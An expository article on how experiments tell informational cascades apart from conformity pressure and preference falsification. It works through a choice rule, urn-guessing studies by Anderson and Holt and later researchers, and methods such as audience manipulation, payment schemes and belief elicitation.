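# Experimental designs that separate informational herding from conformity pressure

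## Two reasons to copy others and why behaviour alone does not separate them

Psychologists and economists distinguish two main reasons people copy others' choices. *Informational influence* is following others because their choices are evidence about what is correct. *Conformity pressure*, which psychologists call normative influence, is following others to gain approval or avoid a penalty for disagreeing. Both can lead to the same behaviour, so researchers have built experiments to tell them apart.

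Suppose a hiring committee of four must choose between candidates A and B. Each member has read a different file of references, and they vote aloud in turn. The first three vote for A. The fourth member's file favours B, but she votes for A too. She may have reasoned that three colleagues with three other files probably know better than she does with one. Or she may still think B is the stronger candidate but not want to argue with the others. Both explanations predict her vote, so nobody could tell from the minutes which is correct.

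A participant's opinion after she leaves the room would help show why she copied the group. *Private acceptance* is a change in the answer a participant gives when nobody in the group can see it. *Public compliance* is agreeing in front of others without changing one's private view. According to the textbook chapter *The Many Varieties of Conformity*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, while normative influence, the subject of Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 experiment, often leads to public compliance.

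The match is loose, though. The chapter also describes someone who starts smoking to please his friends and soon convinces himself that it was a good idea, so a private answer that agrees with the group may have begun as compliance. It also reports psychologist John Turner's argument that the two influences may be impossible to separate fully. A soldier who obeys an order probably does so both because the others are obeying and because he thinks it is right. This is a fair objection to classifying everyday acts as one or the other, but it has less force in a laboratory, where an experimenter can remove one motive and measure how much copying remains.

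### Herds and three kinds of cascade

A *herd* is a run of people who all make the same choice, whatever the reason. The committee is a herd of four, but calling it a herd doesn't explain why the four made the same choice.

Theories that try to explain herds start from the *private signal*, a piece of evidence that only one participant sees, such as a ball drawn from an urn or, here, a file of references. *Signal precision*, written q, is the probability that a private signal points to the true state. An *informational cascade* is a sequence in which people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own signals, so later choices reveal nothing new. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues note in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that "herd" can be used for what people choose and "cascade" for what they believe.

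The idea dates from two 1992 papers. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 diners choosing one after another between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine diners have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal for B cancels what she learned from the first diner's choice, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after. All 100 end up in what is almost certainly the worse restaurant, even though none of them minds being different. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, proved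 under mild assumptions that a cascade almost surely starts in a long enough line, and showed that it will often be wrong.

A *reputational cascade* is a sequence in which people follow earlier choices so that an evaluator will think they are competent. The idea goes back to *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers worried about their standing in the labour market may mimic other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive information. According to Devenow and Welch (1996), a manager may follow the herd either to avoid being evaluated or to prove his quality.

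In a *preference-falsification cascade*, people state or drop a public position because the expected penalty for it depends on how many others state it, while their private views stay the same. The economist Timur Kuran, who supplied this theory, argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a regime that seemed unshakeable. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

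Terminology varies across authors. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) use "reputational cascade" for any cascade in which people seek social approval, which is closer to preference falsification as defined here than to the behaviour of Scharfstein and Stein's managers. They add that informational and reputational cascades ordinarily reinforce each other. When people keep quiet to avoid censure, those who come later take the silence for agreement and revise their beliefs.

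An outsider can infer little from choices alone. Goeree and colleagues give the example of four people who choose A, A, A, B in turn. This sequence can fit cascade theory even though the fourth person broke away. The theory allows the second and third people to follow the first whatever their signals, so the sequence fits if they did this and the fourth held a signal for B. An observer who cannot see the signals can explain any sequence in a similar way. Such explanations assume that people who are exactly undecided always follow the crowd. They fail if undecided people sometimes follow their own signal, but an outsider cannot check that either.

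Informational and reputational herding can also look the same in theory. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) compares the informational model with Scharfstein and Stein's reputational model and finds that each kind of herding can occur without the other. It also finds that when signals are two-valued and independent, and payoffs are suitably chosen, the two models produce the same outcomes from completely different incentives. Scharfstein and Stein had held that reputational herding requires able managers to make correlated mistakes, which an observer could have looked for. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, outside a special case, reputational herding does not require correlated mistakes.

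Bikhchandani and colleagues list the rejection of communism, which began in Poland and spread quickly across Eastern Europe, among the sudden swings their theory is meant to explain. Kuran attributed the same revolutions to citizens who had long hidden their dislike of communism. Both explanations are consistent with the crowds in the street.

### A rule for the choice

A simple rule shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let the value of giving an answer be

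value = R × P + s × w × n

R is the reward for being right, and P is the probability that the answer is right given everything the person knows, including what others have chosen. The weight w is how much the person cares about agreement, and n is the share of earlier speakers who gave that answer. The switch s is 1 if others will see the answer and 0 if they will not. Informational influence works through P, while conformity pressure works through w and only when s is 1.

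Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, take the fourth member's place in turn. Being right is worth 9 points, and both candidates were equally likely at the outset to be the better one. Each file has precision q = 2/3, and the fourth member's file favours B.

Ruth places no weight on agreement (w = 0) and trusts her colleagues to vote on what they have read. She infers from the first vote for A that the first file favoured A. She infers the same about the second file from the second vote, if a member whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own file. The third vote adds no information, because after two votes for A the third member would have voted for A with any file. Ruth therefore has two files for A against her own for B. One cancels hers, and the other leaves a 2/3 probability that A is better. Voting for A is worth 9 × 2/3 = 6 points to her and voting for B is worth 3, so she votes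 for A.

Omar has w = 6 and is convinced that the other three never opened their files. He therefore doesn't treat their votes as evidence, and he uses only his own file to put the probability of A at 1/3. Voting for A is worth 9 points to him, 3 for accuracy and 6 for agreement. Voting for B is worth 6, so he votes for A too.

The general condition, when all earlier speakers agree on A, is that a person goes along if P for A exceeds 1/2 − (s × w)/(2R). Ruth's bar stands at one half. Omar's stands at one sixth as long as the others can see him. Their votes match, but they respond to different changes:

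- If the fourth member hears the three votes and then writes hers on a slip that nobody will trace, Ruth still votes for A, and Omar switches to B.
- If the vote stays public but the chair reads out one more reference, as reliable as a single file and in favour of B, Ruth's evidence is now balanced. She goes by her own file and votes for B. Omar's probability for A drops to 1/5, still above his bar, and he stays with A.

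A third person could trust her colleagues, as Ruth does, and also value agreeing with them, as Omar does. She would vote for A both aloud and on the slip, so the secret vote would not reveal that she also feels the pressure. To detect it, an experimenter has to make the evidence favour a different answer from the group's and then see whether she returns to the group's answer when she has an audience.

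People also match others because doing so is sometimes useful in itself, a reason the rule leaves out. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. Experimenters can remove this motive by paying each participant only for her own correct answer.

### What an experimenter can vary

The experimenter can change four things. The first is the quality of the participant's own evidence. In an urn task, like the one Anderson and Holt used in their 1997 test of informational cascades, the experimenter sets q by choosing the mix of balls. The second is the quality of the peers' evidence, or what the participant believes about it. To change this, researchers often use a *scripted peer*, a group member whose answers the experimenter has fixed in advance. In human studies this is a confederate, which *Conformity* (Adetula, Adetula and colleagues)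 describes as an actor posing as a regular participant.

The experimenter can also use an *audience manipulation*, which changes who will see a participant's answer while keeping the participant's information the same. It is easy to change the information by accident. If all four committee members write their votes at the same moment, the fourth never learns how the others voted, which removes informational influence along with the pressure to conform. A fall in agreement would then not show which of the two had produced the agreement.

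Visibility can substantially change how people vote. In *Threshold Disclosure*, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) ran a voting experiment at UC Berkeley on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Public voting nearly doubled abstention and cut support for the stigmatised option. Some people who dislike the group's answer will abstain rather than endorse it. A design that forces a choice between A and B would count them as conformers or dissenters, even though they would have preferred to abstain.

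Finally, the experimenter can collect a private answer as well as the public one. With an AI agent, the experimenter uses a *private probe*, a separate question whose answer the other agents never see.

The table lists the predictions for each kind of cascade under these changes. The entries for the informational cascade follow Bikhchandani and colleagues. The others follow from the definitions and the choice rule, on the assumption that one motive acts alone.

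| What changes | Informational cascade | Reputational cascade | Preference-falsification cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own evidence becomes stronger | Copying falls, and stops once her evidence outweighs what earlier choices reveal | Copying falls if the evaluator will learn who was right; otherwise it may persist | Public answers change little unless being right outweighs the penalty |
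| The peers' evidence becomes weaker, and the participant knows it | Copying falls | Copying falls if the evaluator knows it too; otherwise it may persist | Little change |
| Fewer people see the answer | No change, if the participant still sees the same earlier choices | Copying falls if the evaluator cannot see the answer; hiding it from peers alone does nothing | Copying falls if those who would impose the penalty cannot see the answer |
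| The participant also answers in private | Private answer matches the public one | Private answer is her best estimate and may differ from the public one | Private answer differs wherever people were hiding their view |
| What should break the cascade | A modest piece of public evidence, or a late participant with a better signal | Pay for being right in place of pay for seeming able, or an evaluator who cannot see the choices | A visible rise in open dissent, or an end to the penalty |

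The row on the participant's own evidence gives the weakest test, since strong enough evidence can reduce copying in all three columns. Weakening the peers' evidence while holding the audience fixed is a better test, as is changing the audience while holding the peers' evidence fixed. Changing the audience can also separate the two kinds of pressure if the experimenter hides the participant's answer from the peers in one condition and from the evaluator in another.

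Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed fragility as a mark of informational cascades. They argued that uniformity sustained by sanctions or a taste for conforming grows more robust as more people join, whereas a cascade of millions still rests on the few early choices that revealed any information, and public information weaker than one person's signal can break it. But Kuran's regimes also collapse after a small push, and Bikhchandani and colleagues concede in a footnote that his model can be sensitive to small shifts for particular parameter values. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence of either mechanism. The kind of news that triggered it is better evidence. A fact about the question itself should make Ruth reconsider, while seeing other people dissent without punishment should make Omar willing to dissent too.

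In groups of AI agents, the reason for copying affects which fix is worth trying. If agents copy because they treat earlier answers as evidence, hiding an agent's answer from the others would do nothing as long as it can still read theirs. Giving agents better evidence might also do nothing if they agree because others can see their answers.

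## The urn-guessing experiment

The standard test for informational cascades is a game in which participants take turns guessing which urn is in use. Anderson and Holt ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each participant sees a private draw, which is a signal of known precision, and hears what earlier participants guessed but not what they drew. Experimenters can work out what each person should have guessed because they know every draw.

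Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*. Urn B holds one *a* and two *b*s. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment with closely related rules, and a round of their version runs like this:

1. The experimenter rolls a die out of sight to pick an urn. Each urn is equally likely.
2. He empties the chosen urn into an unmarked bag.
3. The participants take turns in a random order. Each draws one ball where the others cannot see it. The letter on the ball matches the urn two times in three, so q = 2/3.
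4. She tells the experimenter which urn she thinks it is, and he announces her guess to the room.
5. After the last guess he reveals the urn. Only those who guessed correctly earn money for the round.

Anderson and Holt had 72 participants in twelve sessions, and each session repeated the game 15 times. Alevy and colleagues ran theirs with 54 students, who earned $1 for a correct guess, and 55 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who earned $4. (Some of their participants instead started with a sum of money and lost part of it for each wrong guess.)

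### What the draws are worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and here it is easiest to apply to odds. Before anyone draws, the odds on urn A are 1:1. An *a* is twice as likely to come out of urn A as out of urn B, so each *a* doubles the odds on A, and each *b* halves them. An *a* and a *b* cancel, so all that matters is the net lead. If the *a*s lead by k, then

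probability of urn A = 2^k / (2^k + 1)

A lead of one gives 2/3, or 0.67. A lead of two gives 0.80 and a lead of three gives 0.89.

Suppose the first two participants guess A and the third draws a *b*. If undecided participants follow their own draw, the first two guesses imply two *a* draws. Counting her *b*, *a* leads by one, so urn A has a probability of 0.67 and she should guess A despite her own draw. If she had drawn an *a*, the lead would have been three and she would also have guessed A.

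The third participant's guess therefore reveals nothing about her own draw. The fourth participant infers the same two draws and adds her own, so her guess reveals nothing either. Even if twenty more people guessed A, the public evidence would still consist of only two draws.

The result doesn't depend much on how people break ties. If an undecided second participant tosses a coin, her guess of A is weaker evidence, but a third participant holding a *b* should still guess A, which has a 5/9 probability of being right. The third participant is exactly undecided only if undecided people always copy the previous guess.

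Cascades can also be wrong. Suppose the urn is A and people break ties by their own draw. The first two participants both draw a *b* with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which starts a wrong cascade. They both draw an *a* with probability 4/9, which starts a correct one. In the remaining 4/9 of rounds, the two draws cancel and the third participant is in the same position as the first. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. Following a cascade is still more accurate than relying on one's own ball alone, which gives the wrong answer one time in three.

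### How often people followed

Anderson and Holt report that rational cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses produced an imbalance, but that participants also departed from Bayes' rule fairly often. For *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) obtained the original data and checked the nine sessions in which the experimenters made no extra public draws. In the first two rounds, 84 of 108 guesses agreed with Bayes' rule, compared with 89 of 108 in the last two. Across these rounds, about one guess in five departed from the rule, with little sign that participants learned over the session.

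The overall rate of agreement with Bayes' rule overstates how well people weigh the evidence, because many of the guesses are easy. The first participant only has to report her own ball, and anyone whose ball matches the earlier guesses has no conflict to resolve. Alevy and colleagues found that 78% of 1,647 decisions agreed with Bayes' rule. But the evidence as a whole pointed away from the participant's own draw in only 441 of the 1,647 decisions, and participants followed the evidence in 56% of those 441. Students did so 61% of the time and traders 49%.

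People went against their own draw in 245 decisions and chose the wrong urn in 55 of them, or 22%. This is close to the one in five that the theory predicts, although the 245 decisions include some from sessions with a different mix of balls.

### How much conformity pressure is left

Several features of the game weaken conformity pressure. The experimenter pays participants for guessing correctly, not for agreeing with each other. Participants also know that everyone has drawn one ball from the same bag, so a lone dissenter can explain her guess by the ball she drew. No one else has a stake in her guess. On a hiring committee, by contrast, a lone dissenter may look like a poor judge of people, and her colleagues may remember it.

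The guesses are still public, however, so the switch s in the choice rule given earlier stays at 1, and a participant who puts any weight w on agreement can act on it. The basic urns also make it hard to tell whether she has, because a third participant who holds a *b* after two guesses of A has reason to guess A on either motive, as Ruth and Omar did.

Experimenters can learn more from the second participant. When the ball she draws contradicts the first guess, the evidence is evenly balanced, so even a slight wish to agree should make her copy that guess. But an undecided person might copy for no particular reason, so copying is only weak evidence of conformity pressure. If people in this position regularly go by their own ball, that is better evidence that the pressure is small.

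The traders came from the floor of a single exchange and probably knew one another better than the students did, yet they followed others less. This is weak evidence against the idea that acquaintance raises the pressure to conform, because the traders and students also differed in training and experience and played for different amounts.

### Counting, and urns that penalise it

People who follow two matching guesses may be counting rather than using Bayes' rule. They would add up the draws they have seen or inferred and choose the urn that more draws favor. With the basic urns, counting never gives a worse answer than Bayes' rule, because every draw is equally strong evidence. Good results in the basic game therefore cannot show that anyone used Bayes' rule.

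Anderson and Holt dealt with this in their last six sessions by making the urns asymmetric. Urn A holds six *a*s and one *b*, and urn B holds five *a*s and two *b*s. Drawing an *a* now multiplies the odds on A by only 6/5, while drawing a *b* still doubles the odds on B. A single *b* therefore outweighs three *a*s, because 6/5 × 6/5 × 6/5 is about 1.73, less than 2. After three *a*s and one *b*, a person who counts would choose A, but Bayes' rule gives urn B a probability of 0.54.

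The table shows what different rules recommend in three situations. The probabilities are for the urn that Bayes' rule favours.

| Urns | Earlier guesses | Own draw | Bayes' rule | Counting | Own draw only | Agreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A, A | *b* | A (0.67) | A | B | A |
| Asymmetric | A, A | *b* | B (0.58) | A | B | A |
| Asymmetric | A, B | *a* | B (0.58) | A | A | No majority |

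The middle row matters most for conformity pressure, because the group there has guessed A although the evidence favours B. A participant who also guesses A is either counting or going along with the group. In the bottom row, only Bayes' rule gives B, so a guess of B is fairly good evidence that the participant weighed the draws correctly.

In Alevy and colleagues' asymmetric game, participants had difficulty when counting and Bayes' rule conflicted. Students followed Bayes' rule in 49% of these decisions and traders in 42%, compared with 76% for both groups when the two rules agreed.

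Huck and Oechssler found much the same in Anderson and Holt's data. Of the 79 decisions in which counting and Bayes' rule disagreed, only 39 agreed with Bayes' rule, no better than tossing a coin, while 52 agreed with the participant's own draw. They also pointed out that participants could get the Bayesian answer in every case that could arise with these urns by checking whether the share of *b*s so far was closer to one in seven or to two in seven. Some participants who looked Bayesian may have used this shortcut instead of Bayes' rule.

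The same 79 decisions can be checked for signs of conformity, though Huck and Oechssler did not use them that way. In 30 of them, the participant's own draw and Bayes' rule both favoured one urn and the count favoured the other. Nine of the 30 participants went with the count. If a wish to agree affected the hard decisions, it most likely affected these nine, but people who were only counting would have made the same guesses. In the other 49, the participant's own draw conflicted with Bayes' rule, and 31 people stuck to their own draw. Most of the errors therefore came from people trusting their own draw too much, which is the opposite of what conformity pressure would produce.

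### "Follow your own signal"

Huck and Oechssler reexamined Anderson and Holt's data because of what they had found in their own experiment. To test whether cascades come from Bayesian reasoning, they put the problem on the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayes' rule. Each of 63 students received one of three tasks. The student saw the guesses of imaginary predecessors, was told that all of them had decided rationally, and received a signal of her own. A correct answer and a correct explanation were each worth about 5% of the course grade.

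This removed most of the conformity pressure, because students had no real peers to please and only the examiner would see their answers. It also specified, at least in principle, what each student should believe about the people before her, which Anderson and Holt could not know.

In the first two tasks, the right answer was to go against one's own signal, but only 13 of 42 students (31%) did so. In the third, the right answer was to break with predecessors who had guessed B four times in a row and follow one's own signal, and 16 of 21 students did so. Across the three tasks, 45 of the 63 answers (71%) matched the rule "follow your own signal", while 29 (46%) matched Bayes' rule, according to the counts in the paper's table. The paper's text gives this last figure as 53%. No student gave the correct reasoning in the first two tasks, and only three did in the third.

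The third task has a weakness, since Bayes' rule and one's own signal lead to the same answer. In a larger replication, *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) gave 227 students at a German university three tasks each, and in every task the two led to different answers. Only 248 of the 681 answers (36%) agreed with Bayes' rule, and the other 64% followed the student's own signal. One group of 15 had 36 hours for the tasks and could consult textbooks, experts and each other, but did hardly better, at 38%.

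The researchers also asked students to explain their answers. Of the 248 correct answers, only 58 came with correct reasoning. Another 38 came from students who said they had followed the majority of their predecessors. These students had no live group to please and treated the majority as a guide to the right answer. This is informational influence as defined here, but without the calculation that the theory of informational cascades assumes. The journal version, *Informational Cascades* (2008), reports that fewer than 6% of participants were systematically and consistently rational.

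Spiwoks and colleagues concluded that Anderson and Holt's cascades were probably not real. A row of matching guesses can arise when one person follows the starting odds, the next copies the majority and a third picks at random. This is a fair criticism of the claim that people apply Bayes' rule. It is less convincing as an argument that people don't learn from others, for two reasons.

First, the exam problems were very close calls. In Huck and Oechssler's first task, one predecessor had guessed B, the student's own signal was *a*, and both signals were 90% reliable. The two signals cancel, so the answer depends on the starting odds, which were 51 to 49 in favour of B. If the student thought there was even a one in two hundred chance that her predecessor had made a mistake, she should have followed her own signal. The instructions told her to assume that he had not, but people may find it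 hard to trust a stranger's reasoning that much. The basic urn game leaves far more room for such doubt. After two guesses of A, a third participant with a *b* should still guess A as long as each predecessor had less than about a 24% chance of announcing the opposite of their own draw.

The close margins also make it risky to assume that the audience explains why 56% followed others in Alevy and colleagues' public game but only 31% did in the exam. When counting and Bayes' rule conflicted in the public game, students followed others in 39% of the cases where they should have, and traders in 26%. These rates on hard problems are about the same as the 31% on the exam's hard problems. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that difficulty affected how often people followed more than being watched did.

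Larger collections of data show that people go against their own signal when the case for doing so is strong enough. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1. A perfect reasoner would switch at 1:1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, argued that this overstated the bias, because Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the actual draws, whereas participants knew the true mix of balls. Using the true mix and 30,683 decisions, they found that people became more likely than not to switch once doing so had a 61% chance of being right.

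That threshold fits both sets of results. In the exam tasks where participants should have gone against their own signal, doing so had only a 51% or 54% chance of being right, so someone with a 61% threshold would have kept to her own signal each time. In the basic urn game, following the others gives the third participant a 67% chance of being right, so the same person would follow. Participants also lost little by being cautious. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned, compared with 93% when they should have followed their own signal.

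So participants do learn from others, but reluctantly, and few can explain the reasoning. Some of the reluctance may come from doubt about the people who chose before them. In *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012), participants whose own choices nobody observed made the best choice 77% of the time when their predecessors were human and 84% when they were computers. Some participants in the same experiment made the opposite mistake of following others when they should have kept to their own information, and this cost them much more than being too reluctant to follow did.

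The usual urn game is poorly suited to detecting people who follow others too readily. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) point out in *Lone wolf or herd animal?* that following is usually the right choice after the first few turns, so a person who simply likes to follow looks rational. Someone who trusts only the ball she drew will stand out. The tendency to trust one's own signal that these experiments report may therefore partly reflect which errors the design can detect.

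They fixed this by making participants choose which information to see. Each person could see either a fresh private signal, which was right 70% of the time, or the earlier guesses of the other eight people in her group. The correct answer could change between the two periods. When it had a 90% chance of staying the same, the others' guesses were 82% accurate, which made them the better source. When it had only a 60% chance, their accuracy fell to 58% and the private signal was better. About 63% of participants usually chose the better source. Another 19% mostly chose the private signal and 17% mostly chose the others' guesses, regardless of which was more useful.

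The 17% may enjoy following others, or they may have misjudged what the guesses were worth. Duffy and colleagues warn against assuming a lasting preference. Wanting to see what others chose is different from wanting to be seen agreeing with them. An urn experiment can test for the desire to be seen agreeing only if it changes the rewards for agreement or asks people for their beliefs as well as their guesses.

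## Urn experiments that look for a taste for agreement

Someone with a taste for agreement should follow others even when the evidence favours a different answer. The basic urn game rarely creates that situation, so later experimenters changed what participants were paid for, what they could see, or how reliable their own signals were. The experimenters then looked for copying that someone who cared only about getting the right answer would not have done.

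### Paying for agreement

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the private signals and public guesses of Anderson and Holt's experiment but varied how participants were paid. In one treatment, participants earned money for a correct guess, as in the original experiment. In another, everyone's pay depended on whether the majority guessed correctly. In a third, participants earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right.

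Someone who copies only to be right should copy less under majority pay. Her guess now counts as a vote and informs the people after her, so copying keeps the group from using a draw that only she has seen. In a group of nine with the basic urns, the majority would be right about 86% of the time if everyone announced her own draw, compared with about 79% if people followed cascades. Someone who likes agreeing has no such reason to change. She may even copy more, because her guess rarely decides the majority, which means dissent earns her little.

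Hung and Plott found that cascades formed when participants were paid for their own correct guesses, became much rarer when pay depended on the majority being right, and were substantial when participants were paid for agreeing. The drop under majority pay is fairly good evidence that participants in the ordinary game mostly copy others to be right. They might still have a weak taste for agreement, which the extra value of informing the group could have outweighed.

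The treatment that rewarded agreement gave participants a known reason to agree, and the result was again a run of matching guesses. Such runs are therefore weak evidence of motive. As in the basic game, the guess of a second participant whose ball contradicts the first guess would be better evidence, because a reward for matching the majority gives her a clear reason to copy.

### Whether a herd could still break

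A run of matching guesses is not necessarily a cascade, because the next person might still guess differently if her signal were strong enough. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated cascades from other herds by eliciting participants' beliefs. They replaced the two kinds of ball with a signal that could take any value in a range. Before seeing her signal, each participant set a cutoff, which committed her to A if the signal was above it and B if it was below. The experimenters therefore learned what she would have chosen for every possible signal.

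Suppose each person's signal is a number drawn at random between −10 and 10, and A is right if everyone's numbers add up to more than zero. The first person should set her cutoff at 0, choosing A if her number is above it. If she chooses A, her number is 5 on average, so the second person should choose A unless her own number is below −5. If the second person also chooses A, her number is between −5 and 10 and averages 2.5, so the third person should set her cutoff at −7.5. If the third person chooses A too, the fourth should set hers at −8.75.

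As the run of As continues, the cutoff gets closer to −10 but never reaches it, so some signal could always break the run, which makes it a herd without a cascade. A participant who sets her cutoff at −10 is in a cascade, because she would choose A whatever signal she saw.

A wish to agree would push the cutoff closer to −10 than the earlier guesses justify. But overestimating how informative those guesses are would have the same effect, so a cutoff that is too low does not by itself establish a wish to agree. Doubts about the earlier guesses would push the cutoff back towards zero. Çelen and Kariv tried to explain their participants' behaviour with a model that allows for errors in earlier decisions.

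Errors matter even more in long sequences. Anderson and Holt's groups of six were too small to show whether cascades last. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences with 20 or 40 people each at Caltech and UCLA, and paid $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, each sequence should contain only one cascade, lasting to the end.

| Signal precision | People per sequence | Sequences | Sequences whose first cascade never broke | Average number of cascades | Average predicted by the model with errors |
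|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.54 | 7.31 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 2.99 | 2.81 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.73 | 4.19 |

Cascades kept forming, breaking and forming again. In the treatment with 40 people and weak signals, they lasted two guesses on average, where the standard theory predicts about 37. Cascades were much more stable when signals were stronger. In one extra session with a signal precision of 3/4, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that never broke.

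These breaks were mostly not random, since 84% of the people who broke a cascade held a signal that contradicted it. Participants whose evidence was evenly balanced also followed their own signal 85% of the time, which suggests that they did not care much about agreeing with others. A small taste for agreement could still exist, because anyone who suspects that an earlier participant made a mistake has some reason to favor her own signal, and that reason could outweigh it.

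### How cascades correct themselves

Goeree and colleagues explain this pattern with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive, and know that others do the same. A person who believes that A is right with probability π chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

The number λ measures how sensitive she is to what she stands to gain. At λ = 0 she guesses at random, and as λ becomes very large she stops making mistakes.

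Suppose that λ = 5 and that two people have guessed A with the basic urns. For simplicity, assume that their guesses revealed two *a* draws, so the odds on A are 4:1. A third participant who draws an *a* puts the probability of A at 0.89 and guesses B 2% of the time. If she draws a *b*, she puts the probability of A at 0.67 and guesses B 16% of the time.

A participant holding a *b* is therefore about eight times as likely to guess B as one holding an *a*, and later participants can work this out. A guess of B cuts the odds on A from 4:1 to about 2.4:1. A guess of A raises them only to about 4.2:1, because participants with either ball usually guess A. After a guess of B, a fourth participant who holds a *b* puts the probability of A at only 0.54. She may well guess B too, which can start a cascade on B.

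Wrong cascades break more easily because most people in them hold signals that contradict the cascade. In the treatment with 40 people and the stronger signals, correct cascades lasted 8.3 guesses on average and wrong ones 5.5. The next cascade was correct in more than 21% of cases after a wrong one broke, and wrong in less than 6% of cases after a correct one broke. Correction was slow because the same cascade usually formed again, but in the model, beliefs reach the truth if the sequence is long enough.

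The model contains no taste for agreement, yet it predicts close to the number of cascades that participants produced. The version in the table has one extra parameter for base-rate neglect, which in this game means giving too little weight to what the earlier guesses imply and too much to one's own new draw. This bias makes people follow others too little.

This also weakens Bikhchandani and colleagues' proposal to identify conformity by whether a herd becomes harder to break as it grows. Goeree and colleagues report that cascades became less likely to break the longer they lasted. Their model predicts the same pattern, because when people sometimes break away, each matching guess adds a little evidence. The pattern may therefore reflect either conformity or sensible people allowing for others' mistakes.

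### The average participant follows too little

Weizsäcker's pooled analysis also estimated the payoff of each choice from the experimental data. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 44% of the time. According to an earlier version of the paper, they earned 53% of what was possible in these situations, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

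The comment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues shows how far luck in the draws could distort his estimates. In four treatments, the estimates could imply that the first person to guess, who had seen only her own draw, would do better by guessing against it.

They also applied his method to hypothetical players who made random mistakes but judged the evidence correctly. These players switch more often than not exactly when switching is more than 50% likely to be right, but his method estimated their switching point at about 66% when they made many mistakes and 56% when they made few. Part of the apparent stubbornness therefore came from the method. The share of correct choices when people should have followed others rose from 44% to 60% with the true reliability of the signals.

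The comment's 87% and Weizsäcker's 53% evidently measure earnings against different baselines. The comment compares what participants earned with what the best choices would have earned. The 53% is evidently a share of all the prizes on offer, since tossing a coin would win about half of them, and even the best choices would not have won them all.

Neither analysis gives any sign that the average participant has a taste for agreement. However, an average can hide a minority who follow others too much, and most of these experiments gave participants few chances to follow too much.

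### Participants who know more than the crowd

One way to create such chances is to give some participants better signals than the people they watch. *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) did this with 96 students at the University of Strasbourg. Nine people guessed in turn with signals that were right two times in three. Up to seven others saw these guesses but had signals that were right four times in five. Urn A had a 55% chance of being used, which removed ties.

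A better-informed participant should always follow her own signal in this game. If the others are in a cascade on A and her signal favours B, B has a 62% chance of being right. If they are in a cascade on B and her signal favours A, A has a 55% chance. So an informational cascade should break as soon as her signal contradicts it. Conformity pressure would make her copy the others anyway, but so would a mistaken belief that a long run of guesses contains a lot of evidence.

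Participants faced 107 situations in which they should have broken a cascade, and they broke slightly less than 35% of them. To find out why, the researchers repeated the experiment and asked people to report how likely they thought each urn was. They paid 0.25 × (1 − x²) francs for each report, where x was the probability the person had given to the wrong urn. If she believes A has probability p and reports r, she can expect

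0.25 × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²]

The expected payoff is largest when the reported belief r equals the actual belief p, so a risk-neutral participant does best by reporting honestly. The reported beliefs kept rising as more people made the same guess, even after further guesses should have added nothing. They also closely matched participants' own guesses, whereas people who copied against their own judgment should have reported beliefs that conflicted with their guesses. The copying therefore looks more like a mistake about evidence than compliance, although participants may also have adjusted their reports to fit their guesses.

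March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, also removed the audience. The state was either B or O, with a 55% chance of B. Seven participants guessed the state in public, with signals of medium precision that were right 14 times in 21. Eight others saw these guesses, but nobody in the group saw theirs. The eight had signals that were right 12, 14 or 18 times in 21.

A signal that is right 18 times in 21 gives odds of 6:1. March and Ziegelmeyer estimated that a run of public guesses reveals at most two medium signals, which together give odds of 4:1. The prior odds in favor of B raise this to about 4.9:1. This is still less than 6:1, so an unobserved participant with the stronger signal should never follow the crowd against it.

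The average participant nevertheless copied the majority once the guesses against her signal outnumbered those for it by at least four. These participants lost so much by copying that they would have earned more without seeing the guesses. The switch s in the choice rule was 0, so they could not have been copying to win approval or avoid disapproval.

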